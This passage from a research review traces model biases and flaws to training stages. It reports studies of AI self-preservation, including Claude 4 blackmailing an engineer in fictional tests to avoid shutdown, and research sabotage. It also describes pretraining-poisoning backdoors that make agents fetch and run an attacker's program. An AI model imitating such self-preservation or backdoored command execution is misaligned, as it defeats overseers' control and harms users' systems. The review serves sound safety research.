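Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences, which works equally well at every stage of training. But this method is a poor guide to what a chatbot tells its users, because a model can decline to call Italians lazy and still assign that statement a higher probability than its opposite. They also considered asking the models real questions, but early versions often failed to give a valid answer. A base model that handles questions badly will look neutral or inconsistent on such a test. Sentence probabilities therefore tend to make pre-training look decisive, while questions tend to make post-training look decisive.

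Studies of the networks' internals also got different results for different biases, so the choice of test can't explain all the differences. Yahia and colleagues copied internal states between the base and chat versions of three models while the models processed stereotypes. Copying had about the same effect in either direction, which suggests that both versions represent the stereotypes similarly. Gupta and colleagues found that the directions for misleading cues in base and chat models were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 means identical. Both teams studied models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

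Where a bias comes from therefore seems to depend on its type. A stereotype is an association between words, and a model learns it from ordinary text along with the rest of the language. Sycophancy requires a user to agree with, and most web pages don't have one. A base model has at most read about assistants that flatter people, which may have its own effects, while chat training consists largely of examples in which the assistant does what the user wants. Preferences between countries and parties could come from either stage, because both news articles and chat examples can express them.

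Whether social and political biases come from pre-training or post-training depends largely on whether post-training covers the subject. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They fine-tuned base models on the two sides' answers in various proportions. On questions the training covered, the models gave the more common answer even more often than it appeared in the training data. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction, but less.

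Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences they had created. They started with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which sided with the Democrats on 0% to 99% of the questions where they took a side. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. The formula for preference training predicts this, because when half the pairs favour each side, the two answers get the same average reward and their relative probabilities don't change. DPO neutralised a strong preference only when a clear majority of the data favoured the other side.

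Balanced SFT can therefore erase a political preference from a model's answers, at least on the subjects it covers. But the preferences in this experiment came from an earlier round of SFT, and a preference built up over trillions of tokens might be harder to shift. Earlier training also affected how hard a model's answers were to change. Under one attempt to override them, models that leaned Republican after both rounds changed 2% of their answers, compared with 10% for models that were neutral after the first round and leaned Republican only after the second.

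Real post-training data is seldom balanced, and it often leans the same way as the web. On five of the eight issues that Ceron and colleagues studied, Olmo 3's SFT data leans in the same direction as the pre-training corpora, but more strongly. The reward model that scores answers in preference training may also add the values of its own base model. A bias that remains after post-training may have survived from pre-training, or the model may have learned it again. Steed and colleagues made the same point about biographies, because the web pages used to pre-train RoBERTa and the fine-tuning examples came from the same culture.

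To tell whether a bias survives post-training or is relearned during it, researchers would need to compare models with different pre-training data and identical, balanced post-training. Each half of that experiment has been done separately. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differ only in their pre-training data, but they compared only base models. Liu and colleagues controlled the post-training data but not the pre-training data.

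## Behaviour learned from text about AI systems

One team has done both halves of that experiment, changing the pre-training data and keeping the post-training identical. It studied one kind of behaviour, how a model acts when its instructions describe it as an AI.

The web contains many novels, news stories and technical papers in which AI systems deceive their makers, seek power or resist shutdown. A base model learns from this text how AI systems are usually portrayed. When a chatbot's developer then tells the model to answer as an AI assistant, it may behave like the AI systems in that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the model.

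Nearly every example in chat training shows an AI assistant behaving well, but hardly any puts the assistant in the situations that the stories are about, such as discovering that its developers plan to replace it. The similarity account doesn't predict whether training on ordinary chats will replace such habits in those situations.

### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pre-trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and mid-trained on another 50 billion. The unfiltered model was trained on the ordinary corpus. For the filtered model, the team removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pre-training data, and replaced them with other documents from the same corpus. The other two models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles,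 research papers and film summaries, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI system chooses badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

The team then tested the models on 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from articles and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. They generated none for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

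On the article questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered one 31%, the model with bad examples 51%, and the one with good examples 9%. On the textbook questions, the unfiltered model and the model with bad examples both chose it 40% of the time, compared with 22% for the filtered model and 6% for the one with good examples. The good examples therefore affected choices in new situations, but the bad ones did not.

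The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would give, so it is better evidence of a weak preference than of a leaning towards misbehaviour. This model was also the most prone to choosing an answer by its position, which pulls its score towards 50% because the team asked every question with the options in both orders.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's, with more than 100,000 safety examples in the SFT data. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, the model with bad examples 21% and the model with good examples 9%.

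The filtered model is nearly a clean twin for a natural flaw, because keywords can find most text about AI. The keyword list was deliberately broad, so it also removed some unrelated text. Measured against this twin, the effect of ordinary web text about AI fell from 13.8 points in the base models to 5.8 in the chat models, a retention ratio of about 0.42. For the good examples, with the unfiltered model as the twin, the ratio was 0.68. These ratios are approximate because the base and chat models needed different prompts. When the chat models' prompt said only that they were AI assistants, the ratios were 0.70 and 0.81.

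Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire, and found that post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism.

### The effect of when the data is added

The team also trained versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions:

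| Text about AI | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training, with the "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | None | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered out | None | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples in mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 42% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 0.5 billion | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% |
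| Good examples in mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% |
| Good examples at the very end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% |

In the base models, documents added late had a larger effect than eleven times as many spread over all of training. Higher concentration can't fully explain this. Synthetic text made up half of the tokens in the extra final stage, but only about 1% in mid-training, the same share as in the models that had it throughout.

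The late versions are also the best-controlled part of the study, because they start from the same pre-trained model as the unfiltered one. The versions with examples throughout came from separate runs with the data in a different order. The rise from 34% to 42% or 43% is therefore the strongest evidence that text about misbehaving AI can make a finished chatbot worse. In the late versions, about 30% to 40% of the effect on the base model remained after post-training.

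This makes the last stages of base training the most important for a developer to check. A flaw there is also more likely to come from the developer's poor choice of dataset than from an outsider's web page.

### Why bad examples might help

The most awkward result comes from the model whose training included bad examples throughout. It was the worst of the four main models before post-training, but afterwards it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. It also beat them with all four prompts the team tried and on the textbook questions. Its retention ratio is about −2, so post-training more than reversed the effect.

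Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn a bad behaviour well before post-training can target it. The idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, who studied toxic language. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a feature *i* by its largest overlap with any other:

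$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *vᵢ* is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature has a direction to itself, and 1 that it shares its direction completely with another feature. In a toy network with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As the team added data about them, their entanglement fell towards the average. If toxicity is similarly entangled in a model that has seen little of it, pushing the model away from toxic text also disturbs unrelated abilities. More toxic data could give post-training a clearer target.

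To test this on language models, the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on a clean web corpus plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They used the same amount of clean text for every model and varied the forum's share of the data from 0% to 25%. Simple probes of internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained on the most forum text than in the one trained only on clean text.

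When toxic text made up 10% of the training data, the base model's toxicity score on one set of prompts was 49.5 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. After DPO, the model trained on toxic text scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. The difference after SFT was much smaller, 37.6 against 39.3. The benefit shrank at higher shares of toxic text, and Li and colleagues warn that the best amount has to be found by experiment for each model.

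The squeezing effect may be another reason for the difference between SFT and DPO. The effect is worst when the rejected answers are already unlikely. A model trained on toxic text assigns more probability to toxic answers, so the effect should be weaker when DPO rejects them.

This explanation for the result on misaligned AI is plausible but leaves a good deal unexplained. In the model with bad examples throughout, the rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 8.4 billion tokens of mid-training, before any post-training, even though mid-training contained the same share of bad documents as pre-training. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error that would explain this. Their post-training examples also mostly concern dangerous or offensive requests from users, not an AI system's choices about power or shutdown, so post-training did little to target the planted behaviour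 directly. The same documents also made the finished model worse when they came late in training. Perhaps a concept needs time to separate from others, but nobody has measured entanglement in these models.

### What further fine-tuning did

If elasticity pulls a model back towards its pre-training, ordinary fine-tuning should undo some of the effect of post-training. Tice and colleagues continued training the chat models on about 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' rates of misaligned choices generally stayed at their post-training levels. This result is most informative for the model with bad examples throughout, because post-training had lowered its rate the most and a reversal would have been easiest to detect. A reversal would have been hard to detect in the model with good examples, whose rate was similar before and after post-training.

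Pre-training on good examples changed a model's default choices but did not protect it against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pre-training data helped consistently. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pre-trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

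### Limits of the experiment

A choice between two described actions shows which one the model predicts an AI assistant would pick, but not what the model would do over many steps with real tools. The right choice was also fairly obvious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under a "harmless" prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

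Cost limited the team to one training run for each type of data. Their error bars therefore cover changes in the wording and order of the questions, but not chance differences between runs. This omission matters most for surprising results, such as the benefit of bad examples. The training documents also resembled the test unusually closely. In a separate comparison, 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, were much less effective than documents about the types of choice being tested.

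The team's post-training included no reinforcement learning, and a fuller version might have had as much effect as the good examples did. The released 7-billion-parameter chat versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 scored 8% and 13% under the "harmless" prompt, although neither had trained on the team's documents. Their pre-training data also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from that of pre-training data. Still, these scores make it unsafe to assume that the gap between 34% and 9% would survive a commercial developer's full training process.

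### Documents about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that a different value persisted much less. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama chat model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions, and another copy on questions and answers with a similar message. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, which another language model graded, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%.

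They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. The gap closed partly because the lower score rose. These instructions are unlikely to have taught concern for animals, so the test probably also measures a general ability to answer questions well.

The comparison also favoured the documents, which contained 5.1 million tokens about animals, while the answers contained only 0.2 million. This advantage makes it more surprising that so little unrelated training removed the difference.

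Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a model that had already had chat training. That can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary SFT also greatly reduced the effect in another of their experiments, which started from a base model. The amount of data may matter more. Even the late versions in Tice and colleagues' study were trained on about 100 times as many synthetic tokens. Tice and colleagues also trained all of the weights instead of a small added set.

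The experiment that started from a base model also tested whether a model behaves the way AI systems are described in its training data. One set of documents described AI systems as naturally developing empathy for non-human beings, and the other recommended concern for welfare without mentioning AI. The documents about AI had the larger effect on the model's answers. This supports the hypothesis, although those documents also referred to non-human beings more directly.

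Some of the effect on behaviour towards people lasted longer. In a test of only 15 questions, models trained on the animal documents gave more compassionate answers about humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after ordinary SFT.

### Gaps in Claude's safety training

Evidence from larger models comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situation. They favour the second explanation because nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act. They argue that, without relevant training, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued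 it as the stories in its pretraining data would.

In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to the name Claude. The researchers who reported this also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AI systems that behave well, none of them written to resemble the tests, and then gave it ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

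These results show that text about good AI can improve a model, but not that science fiction caused the original problem. To test that, Anthropic would have to leave the fiction out of pre-training and compare the results. Anthropic's stories worked, whereas rewritten novels had only a weak effect on the smaller models. The stories described the characters' reasons for their decisions, and Anthropic's models may be better at applying a lesson from fiction to a different situation.

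Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like the tests cut the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma. The model trained on this advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have overestimated the effect of the training.

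The team also ran reinforcement learning on versions of a smaller Claude model trained with and without the constitution documents. The versions trained with the documents kept their advantage. This fills part of the gap left by Tice and colleagues. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so the result doesn't show what would happen under long training that rewards only working code or correct sums.

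In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the same company, Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' evidence for wide benefits comes mainly from three kinds of fictional scenario and an automated audit, so it does not rule out failures elsewhere. Such failures are most likely where a model has tools and a task that its safety training did not cover.

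## From corrupted text to an agent's actions

When a chatbot with an inherited flaw gives a bad answer, its user may notice and ignore it, but the same flaw can lead an agent to act before anyone reads the output. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes the first experiment to trace planted text from a pre-training corpus to a command that an agent tries to run.

### A planted command

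The researchers used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 to pre-train models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Planted documents, which made up 0.1% of the tokens, linked a trigger to a command that downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the harm could change long after training.

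All the models then went through the same clean post-training, which turned them into agents that work in a terminal. This consisted of SFT on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands and code, then DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally RLVR on 200 short terminal tasks.

One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which might turn up in a user's own request. The other was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put into something the agent reads, such as a log or a support ticket. The team tested each trigger on about 1,000 new requests, and the agent attempted each one 32 times. The table gives Pass@32, the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

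| Trigger | Weights | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

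These figures are averages over three training runs. Models trained without the planted text never produced the command. The finished poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tests of ability. The file paths in the test appeared nowhere in the planted text, so the models had learned a pattern, not just particular strings.

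After SFT, further clean training made little difference to the file-path backdoor. Because the clean twins always score zero, the largest model's retention ratio from the end of SFT to the end of RLVR is 92.7 / 92.0, or 1.01, compared with 0.80 for the rare string. The similarity account predicts this persistence, since the clean data didn't train the models to respond harmlessly to the trigger. But the RLVR was very light, with 200 tasks that each had a single command as the answer. RLVR for Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts, and training on that scale might have weakened the backdoor.

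### What a success rate of 92.7% means

Pass@32 is pass@k with 32 tries, so it can make a rare behaviour look common. Suppose that every request had the same probability *p* of producing the command on a single attempt. Then

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.073^{1/32} \approx 0.08$$

so an agent that misbehaved on only about 8% of attempts would reach 92.7%.

The measured rate was much higher. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 48.7% of the time after SFT, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after RLVR. The two measures don't match the formula because the requests differed in how often they set off the backdoor. Many did so on most attempts, while about 7% never did in 32 attempts. The final single-attempt rates were 10.9% and 0.7% in the smaller models, and 1.8% for the rare string in the largest model.

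The single-attempt rate is more useful to a company that wants to know how many triggered requests would go wrong. The team prefers Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and an attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable, but the choice of measure matters most for weak backdoors. The smallest model's Pass@32 of 13.1% sounds like a serious problem, but more than 99% of its attempts were harmless.

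The same caution applies to the lowest dose at which the backdoor survived in the largest model. With 2,500 planted documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the rare string produced the command at least once in 32 attempts (Pass@32) for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect seems to be real. But it comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as many planted documents scored only 0.8%.

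Souly and colleagues needed just 250 documents to make a model write gibberish. In the agent study, the team also tried 250 documents, in five single runs covering both triggers and all three sizes, but the finished agents never produced the command. The triggers, planted text and post-training all differed between the studies, but the result fits Souly and colleagues' warning that more complex behaviour may need more data.

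### Why the backdoor appears after clean training

The backdoor barely showed in most of the base models. The test put requests in a chat format that base models have not learned, and they scored close to zero even on harmless terminal tasks. SFT taught them the format and gave them practice in answering a request with a command, so the association from pre-training could then affect what they did. Clean models had the same SFT and never produced the command, so SFT did not create the association.

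The format was only a partial barrier, since one of the three largest base models already scored 85% with the file path. The other two scored below 5%, but all three scored above 80% after SFT. A developer who tested either low-scoring base model would have seen little sign of a problem. Similarly, the advantage from leaked test answers in Kocyigit and Yildirim's study came back after fine-tuning.

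The kind of planted document also mattered. Some documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, and others demonstrated it in example conversations. In the largest model, with the file path as the trigger, Pass@32 was 92.7% for the documents that stated the link and 3.2% for the example conversations. With the rare string as the trigger, the example conversations ended up having no measurable effect.

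The team suggests that examples demonstrating a behavior teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite because they contain so many responses of the same kind. A stated rule is more like a piece of knowledge, and clean training can teach an agent to use a terminal without contradicting that rule. Slocum and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their models applied false claims from documents to quite different tasks, including writing code.

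But the experiment can't show that clean training erased the acted examples. The base models trained on them also scored close to zero, so they may never have learned the behaviour in a form that carried over to a new chat format. The two sets of documents also differed in other ways. And acted examples can have lasting effects, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues used them to plant behaviours that survived SFT and DPO.

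### Opposite trends with size

In this study, larger models had stronger backdoors with both triggers. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for planted preferences between companies. After SFT, their smallest model kept about 40% of these preferences and their largest kept about 14%. If both trends continued, a large commercial model would lose planted preferences but keep backdoors.

The number of planted tokens doesn't explain the difference. It was the same for all three model sizes in the agent study, and in Graf and colleagues' study the larger models were trained on more planted text but retained less of its effect.

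The trigger may explain part of this. A larger model may be better at telling a triggered request from an ordinary one, in which case clean training on ordinary requests would disturb the backdoor less. A preference for Boeing over Airbus has no trigger to separate it from ordinary requests, so general training in how to answer questions could shift it. Backdoors also lasted longer in larger models in *Sleeper Agents*. Yet Sanderson and colleagues switched off a triggered backdoor at every model size they tried, using preferences that directly opposed the planted behaviour. A trigger therefore seems to protect a behaviour only when the clean data doesn't target that behaviour.

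The skills taught by the clean data could also matter. The agents' SFT included tens of thousands of examples of terminal commands and code, which train the skill the backdoor relies on, and a larger model may gain more from that training. Graf and colleagues used general chat and safety examples, which provide no comparable training in favouring one company. But copying out a fixed command takes little skill, so this training alone is unlikely to explain why the largest model's single-attempt rate was about 70 times the smallest model's.

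The agent team hypothesizes that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training, but their data can't rule out that larger models learned the association better initially. The gap between sizes already existed after SFT, the first stage at which the test worked properly, and later stages hardly changed it. Graf and colleagues could measure their base models, and at the highest dose the planted preference was about equally strong at every size, so in their study the loss happened during SFT.

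The rise with model size also looks less certain in the team's smaller-dose runs. In three of these, each model saw about 50,000 planted documents in a corpus scaled to its size. The rare string worked on 0.6% of requests in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Three other models of the middle size saw about ten times as many planted documents in a larger corpus, and none reached 20.8%. The smaller-dose results are from single runs, and results vary widely by chance. With the file path at the full dose, the 1.7-billion-weight model's final score ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the random seed.

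### Insecure code that nobody planted

Agents can also inherit flaws that people put online by accident. Public code contains many security vulnerabilities, and coding models learn from it. They can reproduce these vulnerabilities without a trigger, even if no attacker had access to the training data.

Recent agents write a lot of insecure code. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real vulnerabilities, most of them in public projects. They removed the vulnerable code, often with much of the surrounding project, and asked six leading agents to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks ended in working code. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. The team deliberately chose difficult cases where programmers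 had already made a mistake, so these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary code is insecure.

*SWE-chat* (2026) reports that, in real use, an automatic scanner found new vulnerabilities in code changes that developers left to an agent at about 3.8 times the rate for changes that people wrote alone. The agent may not be the cause of the whole gap, because developers chose which jobs to hand over and a scanner can raise false alarms. Simple inheritance from training data also doesn't easily explain the gap. A model that merely reproduced typical human code should introduce vulnerabilities about as often as people do, unless the developers in the study were more careful than the people who wrote the public code it learned from.

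The most direct link to training data comes from an audit by Wu and colleagues, in which security experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each of six agents. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 had the most word-for-word copies. The team had removed the original code and its version history from the agents' working environment, and the agents had no network access. The word-for-word copies therefore most likely came from memory, although the surrounding code could have helped a model reconstruct some of the original.

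Memory was one of several causes. Kimi K3 tended to leave out any defence that the description didn't ask for. GLM 5.3 often allowed an action by default when the description was ambiguous. All six agents almost always failed to protect against the disclosure of private information, where the secure choice depends on a policy that nobody had written down. A missing precaution of this kind need not come from a particular flaw in the corpus.

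Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the three other agents given this reminder improved by about 16 percentage points. So for many of the tasks, the model knew how to write secure code but did not do so by default. Wu and colleagues suspect that training agents to pass tests contributes to this. Vulnerable code usually passes tests of whether the program works, so it earns the same reward as secure code.

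### Reading against memory

Insecure code can also come from what an agent reads during the task. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same software project, one with secure examples of similar code and one with insecure examples. Across 20 such pairs of tasks in C and C++, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. In a more artificial setting, where the agent wrote a new web application alongside unrelated ones, the share of correct and secure solutions was only 3.4 points lower when the other applications were insecure than when there were none.

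The weights were the same in both conditions, so memorization can't explain these gaps. When asked to check their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they said 76.5% of the time that they had followed similar code in the project. A model's explanation of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.

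This explanation competes with the one from training data, but the two may overlap. The habit of matching nearby code may itself come from pre-training, because most software projects are written in a consistent style, although later training on real projects could also teach it. Neither study establishes how much insecure code is inherited. To measure that, researchers would have to train a second version of each model without the vulnerable code and give both versions the same post-training. Planted flaws do show that models can learn insecure patterns from training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which insecure examples in public code led a coding model to recommend the same insecure pattern.

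### How small errors add up

An agent takes many steps, so even a low error rate matters. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps go right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
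| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

An agent with a 99% chance of being right at each step will make at least one mistake in nearly two out of three 100-step tasks.

Inherited flaws often break the assumption of independence. A model that wrongly believes a certain function is safe will make the same mistake every time it needs that function, and only then, so its risk depends more on which tasks it gets than on how long they are. For the agent backdoor, the formula gives a Pass@32 of 44% from the rare string's single-attempt rate of 1.8%, assuming all attempts were independent and equally risky, but the measured figure was 10.5%. Attempts at the same request tended to succeed or fail together, and some training runs produced much stronger backdoors than others.

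Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share *d* of its errors before they do harm, *p* in the formula becomes *p*(1 − *d*). With an error rate of 1% and 90% of errors repaired, the risk over 100 steps falls from 63.4% to 9.5%. Repair works best when a mistake makes the program fail visibly. A vulnerability usually doesn't, so *d* may be close to zero for the errors that matter most to security. A malicious command may also do its damage in one step, before the agent can repair anything, unless limits on the agent's permissions stop it.

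Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that once an agent has added a vulnerability to a project, the next agent to work there may copy it. The error rate then rises as the work goes on, and the formula understates the risk.

### When looking things up helps

An agent can sometimes correct a false memory by searching for information. Sun and colleagues found that agents wrote more secure code when there was secure code nearby than when they had no related code to read. But to correct a false fact, the agent has to look it up, find a correct source and believe the source over its own memory. If it checks half of the facts it relies on, finds the right answer 90% of the time and follows it 80% of the time, it corrects 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%, of its false memories.

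An agent that is confident of a falsehood has little reason to check it unless something goes wrong. Outdated code is therefore easier to correct than insecure code. If a model has learned an old version of a software library, it may call a function that no longer exists, and the resulting error gives it a reason to check the documentation. An insecure function runs without an error. Even an error message doesn't guarantee a correction, however. Wu and colleagues list wrong library versions among DeepSeek-V4-Pro's typical faults, and found that the agent often attributed problems to its environment instead of running the project's build scripts to check its work.

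The quality of an agent's sources matters as much as whether it consults them. When the only available code is insecure, reading it makes an agent worse, and a web search on a topic that reliable outlets have ignored may return mostly propaganda. Alber and colleagues found that even trusted documents gave only limited help to models trained on medical misinformation. Slocum and colleagues' models gave up claims from a prompt more readily than claims learned in training, which suggests that a false claim learned in training can override a correct page.

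Looking things up gives an agent no such protection against a backdoor, because the agent is responding to a trigger rather than a doubtful fact it might check. A wider search also gives an attacker more places to put a rare trigger. An attacker doesn't have to plant the file-path trigger, because the user supplies it.

### Flaws that enter after pre-training

A company that finds malicious behaviour in its agent can't assume the behaviour came from the web. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Their warning concerns post-training, when a company fine-tunes on somebody else's data or starts from somebody else's model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) adds a less obvious route for attackers, through the environments where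 developers automatically record agents at work to produce more training data.

An attacker may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent model a hidden malicious behaviour. It also reports that leading agents can detect such changes by looking for anomalies in the weights. Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique outside research, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026).

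These routes require more access than posting text online, because the attacker has to get a dataset or model into a company's supply chain. But they give the attacker much closer control over what the model learns, and they leave fewer stages of clean training that could weaken the backdoor. The backdoor may look just like one from pre-training. Comparing the agent with its base model would not reliably show where it came from, because in the agent study a backdoor from the pre-training data usually stayed hidden until SFT.

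## Reward models, distilled models and synthetic data

A flaw can also reach models that never trained on the original corpus. A developer may use a flawed base model to build a reward model, which scores answers during preference training. Another may train a "student" model on a flawed model's outputs, or collect a new corpus that includes text the flawed model generated. These routes can carry a flaw to a model with a different base, whereas Bommasani and colleagues warned about models adapted from the same foundation model.

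### Reward models with inherited values

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the original model's leanings remain after this training. They asked ten leading reward models, all built on Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

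Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "family", lower. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect, and they reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Communion words scored highly in both groups, making up an average of 5 of the ten top-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models and 3.7 in the Llama-based ones. Agency words made up an average of 2.3 of the top ten in the Llama-based models and none in the Gemma-based ones.

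The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to these words, so it predates the reward training. The two model families differ in more than their training data, so the data may not be the only cause.

The team then trained its own reward models from the chat versions of those two models, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 preference pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even that amount did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. A large gap also remained in two models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base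 model's abilities and may preserve its values too.

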